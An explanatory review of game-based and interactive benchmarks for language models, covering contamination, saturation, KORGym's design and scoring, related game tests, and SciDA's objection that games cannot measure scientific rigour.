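# Game-based and interactive benchmarks for language models, and what they can show about scientific competence

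## How game benchmarks work, and what scientific competence includes

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems. Developers use the published scores to compare systems and track progress. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the usual benchmark is a set of questions. The model writes answers, and a program or a person grades them. In a game benchmark, the model instead plays a game with fixed rules. It sees the current state of the game, acts, sees the result and acts again, while a program computes the score. Many game benchmarks are interactive benchmarks, a broader category that includes any test in which the model's actions change what it sees next.

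Some papers, including *KORGym* (2025), which presents a platform of over fifty games, argue that a game can test reasoning separately from remembered facts. Others, including *SciDA*, which presents a benchmark of scientific calculation problems, object that games lack scientific rigour. Who is right depends partly on how the tests work and partly on what counts as scientific competence.

### Why fixed question sets lose value

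Once a question set is public, copies of it spread. Test questions or answers can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, which researchers call contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens: files scraped from benchmark repositories, blog posts and write-ups of solutions, practice data that resembles the test, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a better score. A filter that looks for exact copies will miss paraphrases.

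OpenAI found this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks from public code repositories. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the models OpenAI tested, which came from three different companies, could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem text for certain tasks. OpenAI compares this to giving students the exam and its answers beforehand. They may not memorise everything, but they will do better than students who never saw it.

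*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides more drastic evidence of contamination from four base models, which have had only their first round of training on raw text. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, answered a test question and then wrote out further questions and answers from the same test that were not in its input. It leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. This rule is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some leaked items unaided, but it also misses any leaks the model did not recite. Two of the other models lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points, so contamination does not affect all scores equally.

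Writing a newer test set helps for a while. But *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that repositories, forums and derived datasets quickly copy new benchmarks too. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that a recent publication date does not by itself make a test free of contamination.

Question sets also become less useful when they saturate, meaning that the top models all score near the maximum and the test can no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A result near 1 means that the gap is too small to distinguish from noise. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 scored 0.7 or higher.

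GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions of the GPQA family, is an example of this. In September 2026 the top five models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard scored between 93.94% and 95.45%, a gap of three questions, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. Those scores give a saturation index of about 0.97. The exact value calls for some caution, because Akhtar and colleagues by default replace the number of questions with its square root. Using the full 198 lowers the index to about 0.64. Their count of saturated benchmarks therefore depends on this choice, although the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changes little.

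Benchmarks become outdated quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a question set written to be hard for AI, rose 30 percentage points in one year. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists the original version of that exam as a legacy test, along with GPQA Diamond.

If a test was a good one, saturation can simply mean that models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but their sample included only four private ones, so this is weak evidence that keeping a test private doesn't help. A game that generates a new board every time has no answer key to leak, but it will still saturate unless its makers can also make the boards harder.

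### One episode, step by step

*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive test as a general loop. At round t, the model chooses an action a based on h, the history of everything it has observed and done so far, and the environment returns the next observation o. A complete run, called an episode, ends when the model submits a final answer or uses up its budget.

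Take Wordle, in which the player has six guesses to find a secret five-letter word.

1. The program generates a starting state from a seed, a number that fixes its random choices. Suppose seed 17 picks the word RIGHT. Every model that plays seed 17 then faces the same word, and seed 18 gives another.
2. The program shows the model the visible part of the state as text: the rules, the guesses so far and the marks they earned.
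3. The model replies with a guess. Between model and game sits the harness, the software that passes the model its observations, keeps its notes or memory and carries out its actions.
4. The program checks that the guess is a real word and marks each letter: green for the right letter in the right place, yellow for a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word, grey for a letter that is absent.
5. If the word is still unsolved and guesses remain, the loop returns to step 2. Otherwise the program computes the score, for instance 1 for a solved word and 0 for a failure.

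An episode might go like this:

| Turn | Guess | Marks | Common words still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NIGHT | N grey; I, G, H, T green | EIGHT, FIGHT, LIGHT, MIGHT, RIGHT, SIGHT, TIGHT |
| 2 | FILMS | I green; F, L, M, S grey | EIGHT, RIGHT, TIGHT |
| 3 | RIGHT | all green | solved |

The second guess, FILMS, cannot be the answer, since it has no G, H or T, but it tests four possible first letters at once. Seven candidates remain at that point and only five guesses, so a player who tries them one by one may run out. FILMS leaves at most three candidates with four guesses to go, which makes the win certain. The third guess was partly luck, since three words were left and it had a one in three chance of being right. Testers average over many seeds because a single episode mixes skill and luck.

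The program can check nearly everything in this episode exactly. It has the secret word and the word list, so it can verify each guess, each mark, the outcome and the number of turns. It can also work out which candidates remained after every turn and how well each guess divided them. It cannot establish why the model chose FILMS. The model may write an explanation, but the rules of the game provide no way to check whether it is true.

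Exact scoring is an advantage, as faults in programming benchmarks show. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed, and found material faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem description did not include, so they rejected working solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in that set are also broken.

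Games differ in how much of the state the player can see. Chess is fully observed because both players see the whole board. Poker is partially observed because players can't see their opponent's hand. Wordle is also partially observed, because the secret word is part of the state. When part of the state is hidden, a model may need information from earlier turns to choose its next move. A Wordle player on turn three still needs the marks from turn one, whereas the current board is enough in a fully visible sliding-tile puzzle. In all these games the player knows the rules, and only the state can be hidden.

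### Fresh, multi-turn, realistic

A test can be freshly generated, multi-turn, or close to real work, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. People who praise game benchmarks often speak as if a freshly generated test were also multi-turn, or as if a multi-turn test were close to real work.

A Sudoku grid generated from a new seed is fresh, but the task is not interactive if the model returns the completed grid in a single reply. The task also does not correspond to any real job.

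The situation puzzles of Yue and colleagues are an example of a test that is multi-turn and nothing else. The model reads a short, paradoxical story and has 20 rounds to find the hidden explanation by questioning a judge, itself a language model, which replies only "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". Interaction is essential here, because all six models scored 0% when they had to answer straight away, while the best reached 30.4% when it could ask questions. The zero scores suggest that the models had not memorised the 46 puzzles at the time, but the puzzles are fixed, so later models could memorise the answers if they leak.

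A task can be realistic even if it comes from a fixed list and calls for one reply. An example is writing a database query to answer a question put in ordinary English, which people do at work every day. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives this as an example of a complete real-world task. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks reviewed used such complete tasks.

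A new secret word in Wordle stops a model from recalling the answer, but the model can still recall how to play. Guides to the game explain the trick of using a guess to test several consonants, and any model trained on the web has probably read them. Developers can also train a model on a particular kind of task without ever seeing the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tests how far such familiarity helps in programming by comparing results on 89 familiar tasks before and after small changes to their requirements or starting code. The success rate of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, fell from 83.8% to 68.0% after the changes.

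### The abilities that research needs

Scientific competence includes knowledge of the field and the ability to calculate. It also includes forming hypotheses, designing experiments that can tell them apart, drawing conclusions from imperfect data, and recognizing what the data do not show. The table compares the Wordle episode with a typical GPQA question. In one sample question that Vals AI reprints, 1 person in 400 has a cancer caused by a recessive gene variant, and the model must choose the share of healthy carriers from four options. The solver has to know the Hardy-Weinberg rule from population genetics, take the square root of 1/400 to get a variant frequency of 1/20, and compute 2 × 1/20 × 19/20 = 38/400.

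| Ability | Wordle episode | GPQA question |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | English vocabulary only | Yes |
| Calculation | Hardly any | Yes |
| Forming hypotheses | Yes, but from a closed list of words | No, the question supplies the options |
| Designing experiments | Yes, in the choice of FILMS | No |
| Conclusions from imperfect data | Partly: the data are incomplete but never wrong | No, the figures are given as exact |
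| Knowing what the data do not show | Partly: three words still fit after turn two | No |

The two tests barely overlap, which partly explains why each side in the dispute considers the other's tests irrelevant. The entries marked "partly" need qualifying, though. *GameArena* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which tests models in live games against people, separates deductive reasoning, which draws a specific conclusion from a chain of premises, from inductive reasoning, which draws conclusions from observations that may be false. It tests inductive reasoning with a bluffing game, in which the human player may be lying. Wordle calls for deduction. Its marks are always correct, so a player never has to decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or the product of a faulty instrument. Its score also doesn't penalise overconfidence. A model that plays RIGHT on turn three with certainty earns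 the same point as one that plays it as a guess.

A single total score can hide which abilities a model has. A model might earn a high average on a "science" test entirely through knowledge and calculation. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed had a target defined as a composite of several abilities, and they recommend measuring those abilities separately.

### Two kinds of validity

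Psychologists faced this difficulty long before anyone tested a language model, because they cannot observe traits such as personality directly. In their terms, construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Predictive validity is how well its scores predict performance on the real task.

Suppose a licensing office used a written quiz on road signs as its only test of driving skill. The quiz would have poor construct validity, since someone who had never driven could get full marks. To find its predictive validity, the office would compare scores with accident records over the following years. Predictive validity might be decent, perhaps because careful people both study for quizzes and drive cautiously. The quiz would then predict safe driving without measuring driving skill. Bean and colleagues count prediction as one of several kinds of evidence for construct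 validity, but a test can have decent predictive validity and poor construct validity, as in this example.

The review gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. AIME questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them poorly predicts how well it will handle large, awkward numbers. Only 53.4% of the articles in the review offered any evidence for construct validity, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. The review stops at 2024, before many of the current game benchmarks appeared.

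The two terms lead to different experiments when applied to Wordle. To test the claim that the game measures the design of experiments, a researcher could let a program pick every guess but the last at random, leaving the model only the deduction. If the win rate hardly changed, the score could not depend much on how well the model chooses its tests. Testing whether good Wordle models will make good research assistants requires giving the same models research work and comparing the results.

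## The case for games that need no subject knowledge: KORGym

A model may miss the cancer-gene question from GPQA because it doesn't know the Hardy-Weinberg rule or because it misapplies it, and it may answer correctly by reasoning or by remembering a near-identical textbook exercise. The score doesn't separate these cases. Some researchers therefore prefer knowledge-orthogonal tests, in which success depends on following and combining given rules rather than on facts learned in training. If every model receives the same complete rules, ignorance of the subject can't explain a failure, and any difference in scores should come from reasoning.

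This view is about measurement, so people who hold it can still think knowledge is important. A developer whose model fails at physics problems has to decide whether to improve its knowledge of physics or its reasoning, and a test that mixes the two doesn't show which one is lacking.

### From KOR-Bench to KORGym

The term "knowledge orthogonality" comes from *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024), which defines it as independence between a model's background knowledge and the rules stated in a task. Background knowledge may help, but the answer must depend on the rules. The team wrote 125 rules, with ten questions for each, in five categories: invented mathematical operations, logic, ciphers, puzzles and counterfactual stories. They altered the rules to keep them from matching common training data.

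One of the counterfactual questions lists facts about the fictional world of *Attack on Titan*, where an extremely cold mineral called Iceburst Stone exists, and asks for the most reliable way to preserve food. The correct answer is the stone. Ma and colleagues count how often each model instead chooses refrigeration, the sensible answer in real life.

They also ran an experiment that tests the idea directly, by asking the questions without the rules. If the answers really depend on the rules, scores should collapse. These are the percentages of correct answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024:

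| Category | With the rules | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 86.0 | 12.8 |
| Logic | 52.4 | 27.2 |
| Ciphers | 42.8 | 0.8 |
| Puzzles | 16.8 | 12.8 |
| Counterfactual stories | 92.0 | 9.2 |
| All | 58.0 | 12.6 |

The idea holds up well for most of KOR-Bench. In the counterfactual stories, GPT-4o gave the real-life answer 81.6% of the time without the rules and only 4.8% of the time with them. The exception is the puzzles, the part of the benchmark that most resembles a game, where having the rules gave GPT-4o ten more correct answers out of 250. Perhaps the questions revealed the rules, or GPT-4o already knew puzzles of this kind, or it was too weak at them for the rules to help.

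Knowledge is also hard to keep out of individual items. One cipher uses the layout of an ordinary telephone keypad, which certainly appears in a model's training data. It writes each letter as a key number and a number of presses, so that F becomes 3^3 and G becomes 4^1. A word-ladder puzzle asks for the fewest single-letter changes that turn HEAD into TALE, with a valid word at every step. The official answer is five, by way of HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. But if the old verb *hele* (to hide) counts as valid, a solver who knows it can do it in four, by way of HELD, HELE and HALE.

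Across 21 models, KOR-Bench scores correlated most closely with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Ma and colleagues cite this correlation in support of their benchmark because MMLU-Pro requires more reasoning than its predecessor. But in their review of earlier work, they also list MMLU-Pro among the benchmarks that depend on knowledge. The 21 models also varied greatly in size, and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so the correlation is weak evidence of which ability the two tests share.

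Another limitation of KOR-Bench is that its answers can leak, because it is a fixed list of single-reply questions. Its makers recognised this and planned to generate variants automatically, for instance by changing the cipher keys. *KORGym*, which several of the same researchers released in May 2025, takes that plan much further by replacing the questions with games. Its name combines KOR-Bench with Gymnasium, a software toolkit for training programs by trial and error in simulated environments. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, developed it with the research community M-A-P and Beihang University. It later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

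Games were already a popular way to test models, but *KORGym* argues that existing benchmarks often stay within one domain and so miss much of a model's general reasoning. Four other game benchmarks also have limits as tests of general reasoning. LogicGame tests whether a model can follow given rules and plan with them, but the model replies only once and doesn't see the consequences. TextArena's text games last many turns, but models compete against each other, so a score depends on the opponents. SPIN-Bench ranges from planning puzzles to the negotiation game Diplomacy, where persuading other players matters as well as reasoning from rules. gg-bench goes further than KORGym to avoid familiar games by having a language model invent them, but they are all two-player contests, scored by win rate against an opponent trained on that game.

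### How the platform runs and scores a game

KORGym contains 51 games in six groups: mathematics and logic, control and interaction, puzzles, space and geometry, strategy, and multimodal games, which use pictures as well as text. According to KORGym's website, every game has the same three functions. "Generate" sets up a new instance, "print board" turns the current state into a prompt, and "verify" reads the model's action, updates the state and computes the score.

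In 2048, the three functions run the same loop as in the Wordle episode. The player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid, and equal tiles merge into their sum. When the model replies "left", verify slides the tiles, adds the points for any merger and returns control to print board. A separate module sends requests to many models in parallel and saves partial results, so an interrupted run can resume. To add a game, a developer has to write only the three functions.

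KORGym tests each model on 50 seeds in single-reply games and on 20 environments of up to 100 rounds each in games with several turns. These samples are large enough to detect big differences between models but not small ones. If a model solves half of the 50 instances in an all-or-nothing game, its score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points. Averaging over dozens of games shrinks that margin, so the overall scores are more reliable than the ranking on any one game.

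Three scoring rules cover all 51 games. Some award 1 for success and 0 for failure. Where an answer has several parts, the model earns the fraction it gets right. Games like 2048 add up points as play goes on, and their totals can run into the thousands. A plain average would let those games swamp the rest, so *KORGym* rescales the scores before combining them:

1. If scores in a game exceed 1, replace each score x with ln(1 + x), the natural logarithm of one plus the score.
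2. For each game, subtract the lowest score among the tested models and divide by the gap between the highest and the lowest. The best model now has 1 and the worst has 0.
3. Average the results over the games in each dimension.

Suppose three models score 10, 100 and 1,000 in a game. Adding one to each score and taking the natural logarithm gives 2.40, 4.62 and 6.91. The middle model gets (4.62 − 2.40) / (6.91 − 2.40) = 0.49, so the three final scores are 0, 0.49 and 1. If a fourth model is added and scores 10,000, its logarithm is 9.21, and the final scores of the original three become 0, 0.33 and 0.66, even though their game scores have not changed.

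Adding a model can even reverse the order of two existing ones. In the following invented example, a dimension consists of two games, and no raw score exceeds 1, so the logarithm doesn't apply.

| Model | Game 1, raw | Game 2, raw | Mean without D | Mean with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 1.0 | – | 0.50 |

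B ranks above A until D is added. D's high score in game 2 stretches the scale for that game, which shrinks B's advantage there, while A's advantage in game 1 stays the same. A then ranks above B. This is a reason for caution in using the method to judge whether A or B reasons better, since the result can depend on D.

When all the models tie on a game, the highest and lowest scores are equal and step 2 would divide by zero, so KORGym gives every model 0.5. This happened with Spider Solitaire, in which no model scored at all. It doesn't affect the ranking, since all the models gain equally, but once one model scores a point in Spider Solitaire, the others will drop from 0.5 to 0.

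### The results of 2025

The first round of tests covered 19 language models and 8 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. OpenAI's o3-mini came first with an average of 82 out of 100, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 79. GPT-4o scored 22. The average of 82 means that o3-mini was usually close to the best of the models tested, not that it won 82% of its games. GPT-4o was usually much closer to the worst. *KORGym* also found that models from the same family tend to share strengths and weaknesses, and that proprietary models did better than those with downloadable weights.

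All of those models are now old. In December 2025 *KORGym*'s leaderboard still covered only the original set, and nobody appears to have published scores for newer models since, so it is unclear whether the platform can still separate the best systems or whether they all score near its maximum. A developer who tested a new model would also have to recalculate the other models' scores, which is possible using the raw figures in the paper's appendix.

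Recalculating the dimension scores from those raw figures also shows that the first three columns of the main results table have the wrong headings. The columns hold the scores for control, puzzles, and mathematics and logic, in that order. The overall averages are correct, but anyone who has quoted a model's "puzzle" score from the table has probably quoted its score for mathematics and logic.

When *KORGym* forbade models to use a particular style of reasoning, their average scores rose. This complicates the claim that the scores measure reasoning ability. The restriction cannot have given the models an ability they lacked, so their unrestricted scores partly reflect which approach they tend to pick. A model that habitually picks a bad approach may reason better than its score indicates.

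The platform also offers some games as both text and images, with the same rules and best moves in both versions. If a model plays well from text but badly from images, its problem is reading the board, which someone who saw only the image results would mistake for poor reasoning.

### Familiar games and practised models

A model can still recall a familiar strategy when the seed is new, as it can in Wordle. KORGym includes Wordle, Sudoku, Tower of Hanoi and 2048. *KORGym* describes its games as traditional puzzles and classic video games, but no one seems to have measured how often such games appear in training data.

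In Tower of Hanoi the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The usual solution for n discs is to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest to the target peg, then the n − 1 on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves and is a standard example of recursion in programming textbooks. A model that remembers the method doesn't have to discover a plan, but it still has to carry out a long sequence of moves without losing its place, which is a narrower ability than general reasoning. The rules in the prompt are enough to solve the puzzle, as knowledge orthogonality requires, but a model may still rely on a solution it remembers.

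KORGym is weaker than KOR-Bench here because it keeps the familiar rules of its games, although it varies the instances. KOR-Bench altered its rules but used fixed questions. A Tower of Hanoi with one strange extra rule, generated afresh for each run, would combine the strengths of both. Hidden-rule games such as ARC-AGI-3 don't state the rules at all.

A related problem is that a model may have practised the games it is tested on. *KORGym* cites a model from ByteDance's Doubao family as evidence that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, improves reasoning in games. But ByteDance had trained that model on mazes and Sudoku, which are both among the 51 games, and it ranks second in each. The training may well have had wider benefits, since two games cannot account for its results on all the others, but a comparison meant to show this should leave out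 the games it practised. The mislabelled table also lists this model's puzzle score as 0.84, which is really its score for mathematics and logic.

### Teaching the strategy, or watching a player learn it

If only some models know a game's strategy, a tester can also make the comparison fairer by teaching it to all of them. *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) does this for eight games, including Othello, Connect4 and Texas Hold'em poker. Its prompts contain the full rules and advice from expert human players. Each pair of models plays 20 matches, with each model moving first in half.

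Lin and colleagues also check the steps that lead to a move. In Surround, two players steer growing lines and try to make each other crash. Before moving, a model must answer questions about what is in the four neighbouring cells, which moves it can make, and whether each leads to a safe path of at least ten empty cells. A program checks the answers. GPT-4o averaged 0.52 out of 1 on such questions across the games, and models that did well on them generally won more matches. Testers therefore get many results per match instead of a single win or loss, and these results don't depend on the opponent's strength.

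The drawback is that the questions assume one way of thinking about the game. The team found that overly strict instructions could hold back models with strong reasoning of their own, and gave those models looser prompts. The contamination argument is also stronger for some games than others. Othello has around 10²⁸ possible states, far too many to memorise. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478, yet models still played it surprisingly badly.

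*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language-model agents can pick up a strategy by playing, as people can. In Othello, a beginner tends to choose the move that flips the most discs, which often leaves few good moves later. The researchers used a program to find positions where this greedy move was a trap, and measured how often the player found a better one. They built similar measures for Four in a Row and for a game about fencing in a cat. Over repeated games, people moved fairly steadily from greedy choices to longer-term ones. Agents designed to store and reuse lessons from earlier games made noisy gains that often didn't last. A benchmark like KORGym, which averages separate episodes, can't detect this difference, because an agent that begins badly and learns can get the same average as one that stays mediocre throughout.

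### Formal rules and exact answers

General game playing, a field that began in the 2000s, offers a way to avoid scores that depend on the other contestants. Its researchers build programs that receive the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal logical language and must play it without further help. In this language, a game state is a list of facts, such as which piece stands on which square, and rules derive the next list from the current one and the players' moves. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four language models from 2024 and 2025 the rules of 35 games in this form. The models had to predict the next state, list the legal moves, or follow the game for several steps, rather than play well, and a simulator computed the exact answers.

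The study scores each answer by Jaccard index and by exact success. The Jaccard index is the number of facts shared by the model's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number of facts that occur in either. If the true state has 20 facts and a model gets 19 right but replaces the last with a false one, the index is 19/21, or 0.90. Exact success requires every fact to match, so the same answer scores zero. Neither score depends on how other models perform, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's results stay the same when new models are tested.

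Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, predicted the next state exactly in 95.6% of cases. It did worse at listing every legal move, with 83.9% overall and only 15% in chess. After five steps, its tracking of the game was exact in 73.4% of cases. If errors were independent, a success rate of 95.6% per step would give about 80% after five steps. The actual result is only modestly lower, and the five-step task also required the model to work out the starting state. Small errors adding up would therefore account for most of the decline.

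To test how much models rely on familiar words, Świechowski and colleagues replaced the names in the game descriptions but kept the logic the same. A rook might become "term12", an unrelated dictionary word such as "forest", or a random string of characters. The table gives exact success after five steps, in percent.

| Model | Original names | Numbered terms | Dictionary words | Random strings |
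|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

The paper describes the loss as mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-OSS 120B, which lost at least three quarters of its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro still got most of the renamed games right, which is good evidence that a strong model can reason from rules alone. The drop in scores doesn't prove that models had memorised the games, because meaningful names also make a game easier to follow, for people as well as models.

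Some of the mistakes more directly suggest that models were using outside knowledge. The description of a trading game called *farmers* omits two common-sense rules, under which a player who acquires a new kind of goods loses the old ones. Models applied the missing rules anyway. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained errors, it identified the omission. Filling such a gap would be helpful in ordinary work, but it is a mistake in a knowledge-orthogonal test, where the task is to follow the rules as written.

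### Games about gathering evidence

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents 474 games in which the model must choose what to find out, which predicting the next state does not require. Each game hides a set, a sequence, a tree or a graph (a network of linked points). The model knows the rules and asks questions until it is ready to submit an answer. In the simplest example, the model has to find a secret number between 1 and 4. It can check one specific number, ask if the secret number is odd, or ask if it lies in the upper half of the range. Asking about oddness and then about the upper half always identifies the number, while guessing numbers one at a time may take three questions.

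Language models proposed more than 2,000 candidate games, and the researchers removed those that were too easy, too hard or badly specified. Each remaining game has five difficulty levels, for a total of 2,370 instances. Because models wrote the rules, some of the games probably resemble familiar ones, though their hidden content varies. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74.2% of the instances and Claude 4.5 solved 73.6%, though Claude took nearly twice as many turns. GPT-5.4 solved 49.2%, fewer than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved 65.5%.

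Some of the failures were caused by formatting errors rather than poor reasoning. Any reply that breaks the required format ends the episode, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 316 episodes this way. If that count covers all 2,370 instances, formatting errors caused about half of its failures, and it solved roughly 86% of the episodes in which it kept to the format. Formatting errors caused about a tenth of GPT-5.4's failures. A test that removes subject knowledge can still measure something besides reasoning, in this case the ability to keep to a format over many turns.

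Fan and colleagues also ran a comparison in which they gave models the answers to all the possible questions at the start. This shows how much the score depends on asking good questions. In a separate test, the program gave a false answer to the model's second question and corrected it on the next turn. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Model | Asks its own questions | Receives all the evidence | Has one answer corrected |
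|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2 | 70.8 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 54.8 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45.5 | 42.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.7 | 46.3 | 36.0 |

With free access to all the evidence, two models scored slightly higher and two slightly lower. Scores should have risen much more if choosing questions were the main difficulty. Most likely, the models struggled mainly to draw conclusions from the evidence, and the benchmark measures evidence gathering less than its design suggests. Alternatively, the full set of answers may have been long enough to distract the models, which would hide a real benefit. Giving them only a small, well-chosen set of answers could settle this.

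In another experiment, the team rewrote the games as problems in fields such as healthcare or transport without changing the underlying puzzles. The points of a graph might become patients in a contact network, for example. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by three to seven percentage points, depending on difficulty, and Claude 4.5's fell by less than four. In the general game playing results, by contrast, models did worse when meaningful names were removed. Those names fitted the rules, so they could serve as hints, whereas the hospital story adds words that the puzzle doesn't need. Both results suggest that the wording of a problem affects how well models reason about it, so a score on abstract games may not carry over unchanged to a problem about real patients.

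The corrected answers caused the largest losses in the table, up to 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model had to discard one observation and any conclusions drawn from it, while keeping the rest. Scientists have to do the same whenever a measurement turns out to be wrong, but the task is easier in these games because the program identified the false answer and supplied the true one on the next turn.

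## The objection that games lack scientific rigour: SciDA

Zhou, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *SciDA* that game-based benchmarks lack rigour and cannot accurately assess scientific problem-solving. The paper appeared in June 2025, a month after KORGym. They accept that KORGym generates fresh instances, but describe benchmarks of this kind as focused on "game-based interactions, linguistic adaptability, or toy problems". Their alternative, also called SciDA, puts new numbers into science problems.

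The criticism takes up only a few sentences. SciDA does not discuss any particular game or compare models' scores on games with their scores on science problems.

SciDA and KORGym both come from ByteDance's Seed research group and the M-A-P community. Ge Zhang and Wenhao Huang are corresponding authors on both papers, and Junting Zhou, one of SciDA's two lead authors, also contributed to KORGym. People who had just released a game benchmark presumably saw some value in it, so the disagreement is mostly about what each test is for.

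### What "rigour" could mean

*SciDA* does not define rigour, so its objection could be that KORGym has no scientific content, requires no exact quantitative work, measures poorly, or is unrealistic.

KORGym certainly has no scientific content, because its makers set out to exclude it. The formal definition of knowledge orthogonality in *KORGym* shows how strict they were. It compares P(R), the confidence that the stated rules alone give a solver in the right answer, with P(R, K), the confidence that the rules and background knowledge give together. The "knowledge impact factor" is

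β = (P(R, K) − P(R)) / P(R)

and a task qualifies only if β is at most a very small positive number. The cancer-gene question from GPQA fails this test badly. A solver who doesn't know the Hardy-Weinberg rule has to guess among four options, so P(R) is about 0.25. A solver who knows it can be almost certain, which makes β about (1 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 3. Any good exam question in genetics would fail for the same reason. A benchmark that meets the definition cannot also test knowledge of a science, so the complaint is correct, but it describes KORGym's purpose rather than a defect.

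The complaint about quantitative work is only partly right, because some games do require calculation. In Square Addition, the model works out column sums from symbols that stand for numbers. In other games, it has to find the shortest distance between two cities or the minimum time to finish several building projects. GPT-4o solved none of the Square Addition instances and o3-mini solved 88%, so the arithmetic is not trivial. But the model never has to choose a physical formula, convert units or decide how many digits to keep, all of which are routine in science.

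The charge of weak measurement has some basis, because KORGym uses small samples and scores each model relative to the others, though SciDA mentions neither problem. KORGym's separate scores for each kind of reasoning may also be less informative than they seem. KORGym reports a principal component analysis, which looks for the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. A single component accounted for 91.9% of the variation, so a model that did well in one kind of game usually did well in the others. This may be partly because the models ranged from very small to very large. Games do have the advantage that a program can check every move exactly.

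KORGym's tasks, such as trapping a cat on a hexagonal grid, are also clearly unlike real scientific work. But SciDA is open to the same objection, because its own problems come from competitions and textbooks.

### How SciDA builds a problem

Students with competition experience collected problems from the science olympiads (international contests for secondary-school pupils), training books and university textbooks. Medallists, coaches and professors supplied over 20% of the set from private or original material. A second team kept only difficult calculation problems whose numerical answers depend on variables. A third team marked the variables in each problem and wrote a Python program to compute the answer. *SciDA* reports about 1,000 problems, but the percentages in its results fit 967: 339 in mathematics, 334 in physics, and 147 each in chemistry and biology.

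For each variable, the annotators set a physically sensible minimum and maximum. The benchmark then draws each value independently and uniformly from its range. SciDA gives m, k and v₀ as examples of variables, and the following invented problem uses all three.

1. The template reads: "A block of mass m slides at speed v₀ over a frictionless floor and hits a spring of stiffness k. How far does it compress the spring?"
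2. The original version has m = 2 kg, k = 200 N/m and v₀ = 3 m/s. The block's kinetic energy, ½mv₀², turns into spring energy, ½kx², so x = v₀√(m/k) = 3 × √0.01 = 0.3 m.
3. The benchmark draws new values, say m = 3.17 kg, k = 412 N/m and v₀ = 4.63 m/s.
4. The program puts them into the same formula and gets 0.406 m.
5. The model sees the problem with the new values and replies once. Its answer counts as correct if it is close enough to 0.406.

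How close an answer must be to count as correct matters a good deal. A model that rounds m/k to 0.008 before taking the square root gets 0.414 m, which is 2% too high. SciDA refers to a tolerance but doesn't specify it.

Drawing values independently can also produce combinations for which a problem's formula is invalid. Suppose the block must first cross a rough strip of length d with friction coefficient μ, and the question asks how much energy the spring stores. The formula is ½mv₀² − μmgd, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With m = 2 kg, v₀ = 2 m/s, μ = 0.4 and d = 1 m, it gives 4 − 7.85 = −3.85 joules. The block would actually stop on the strip and the spring would store no energy, so a program that only applied the formula would mark the correct answer, zero, as wrong. SciDA tested each program on five sets of values to catch such faults, but a fault that occurs in 5% of draws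 has a 77% chance of not appearing in any of the five. Some of the errors that SciDA counts against models might therefore be errors in its own answers, though nobody has shown how many, if any.

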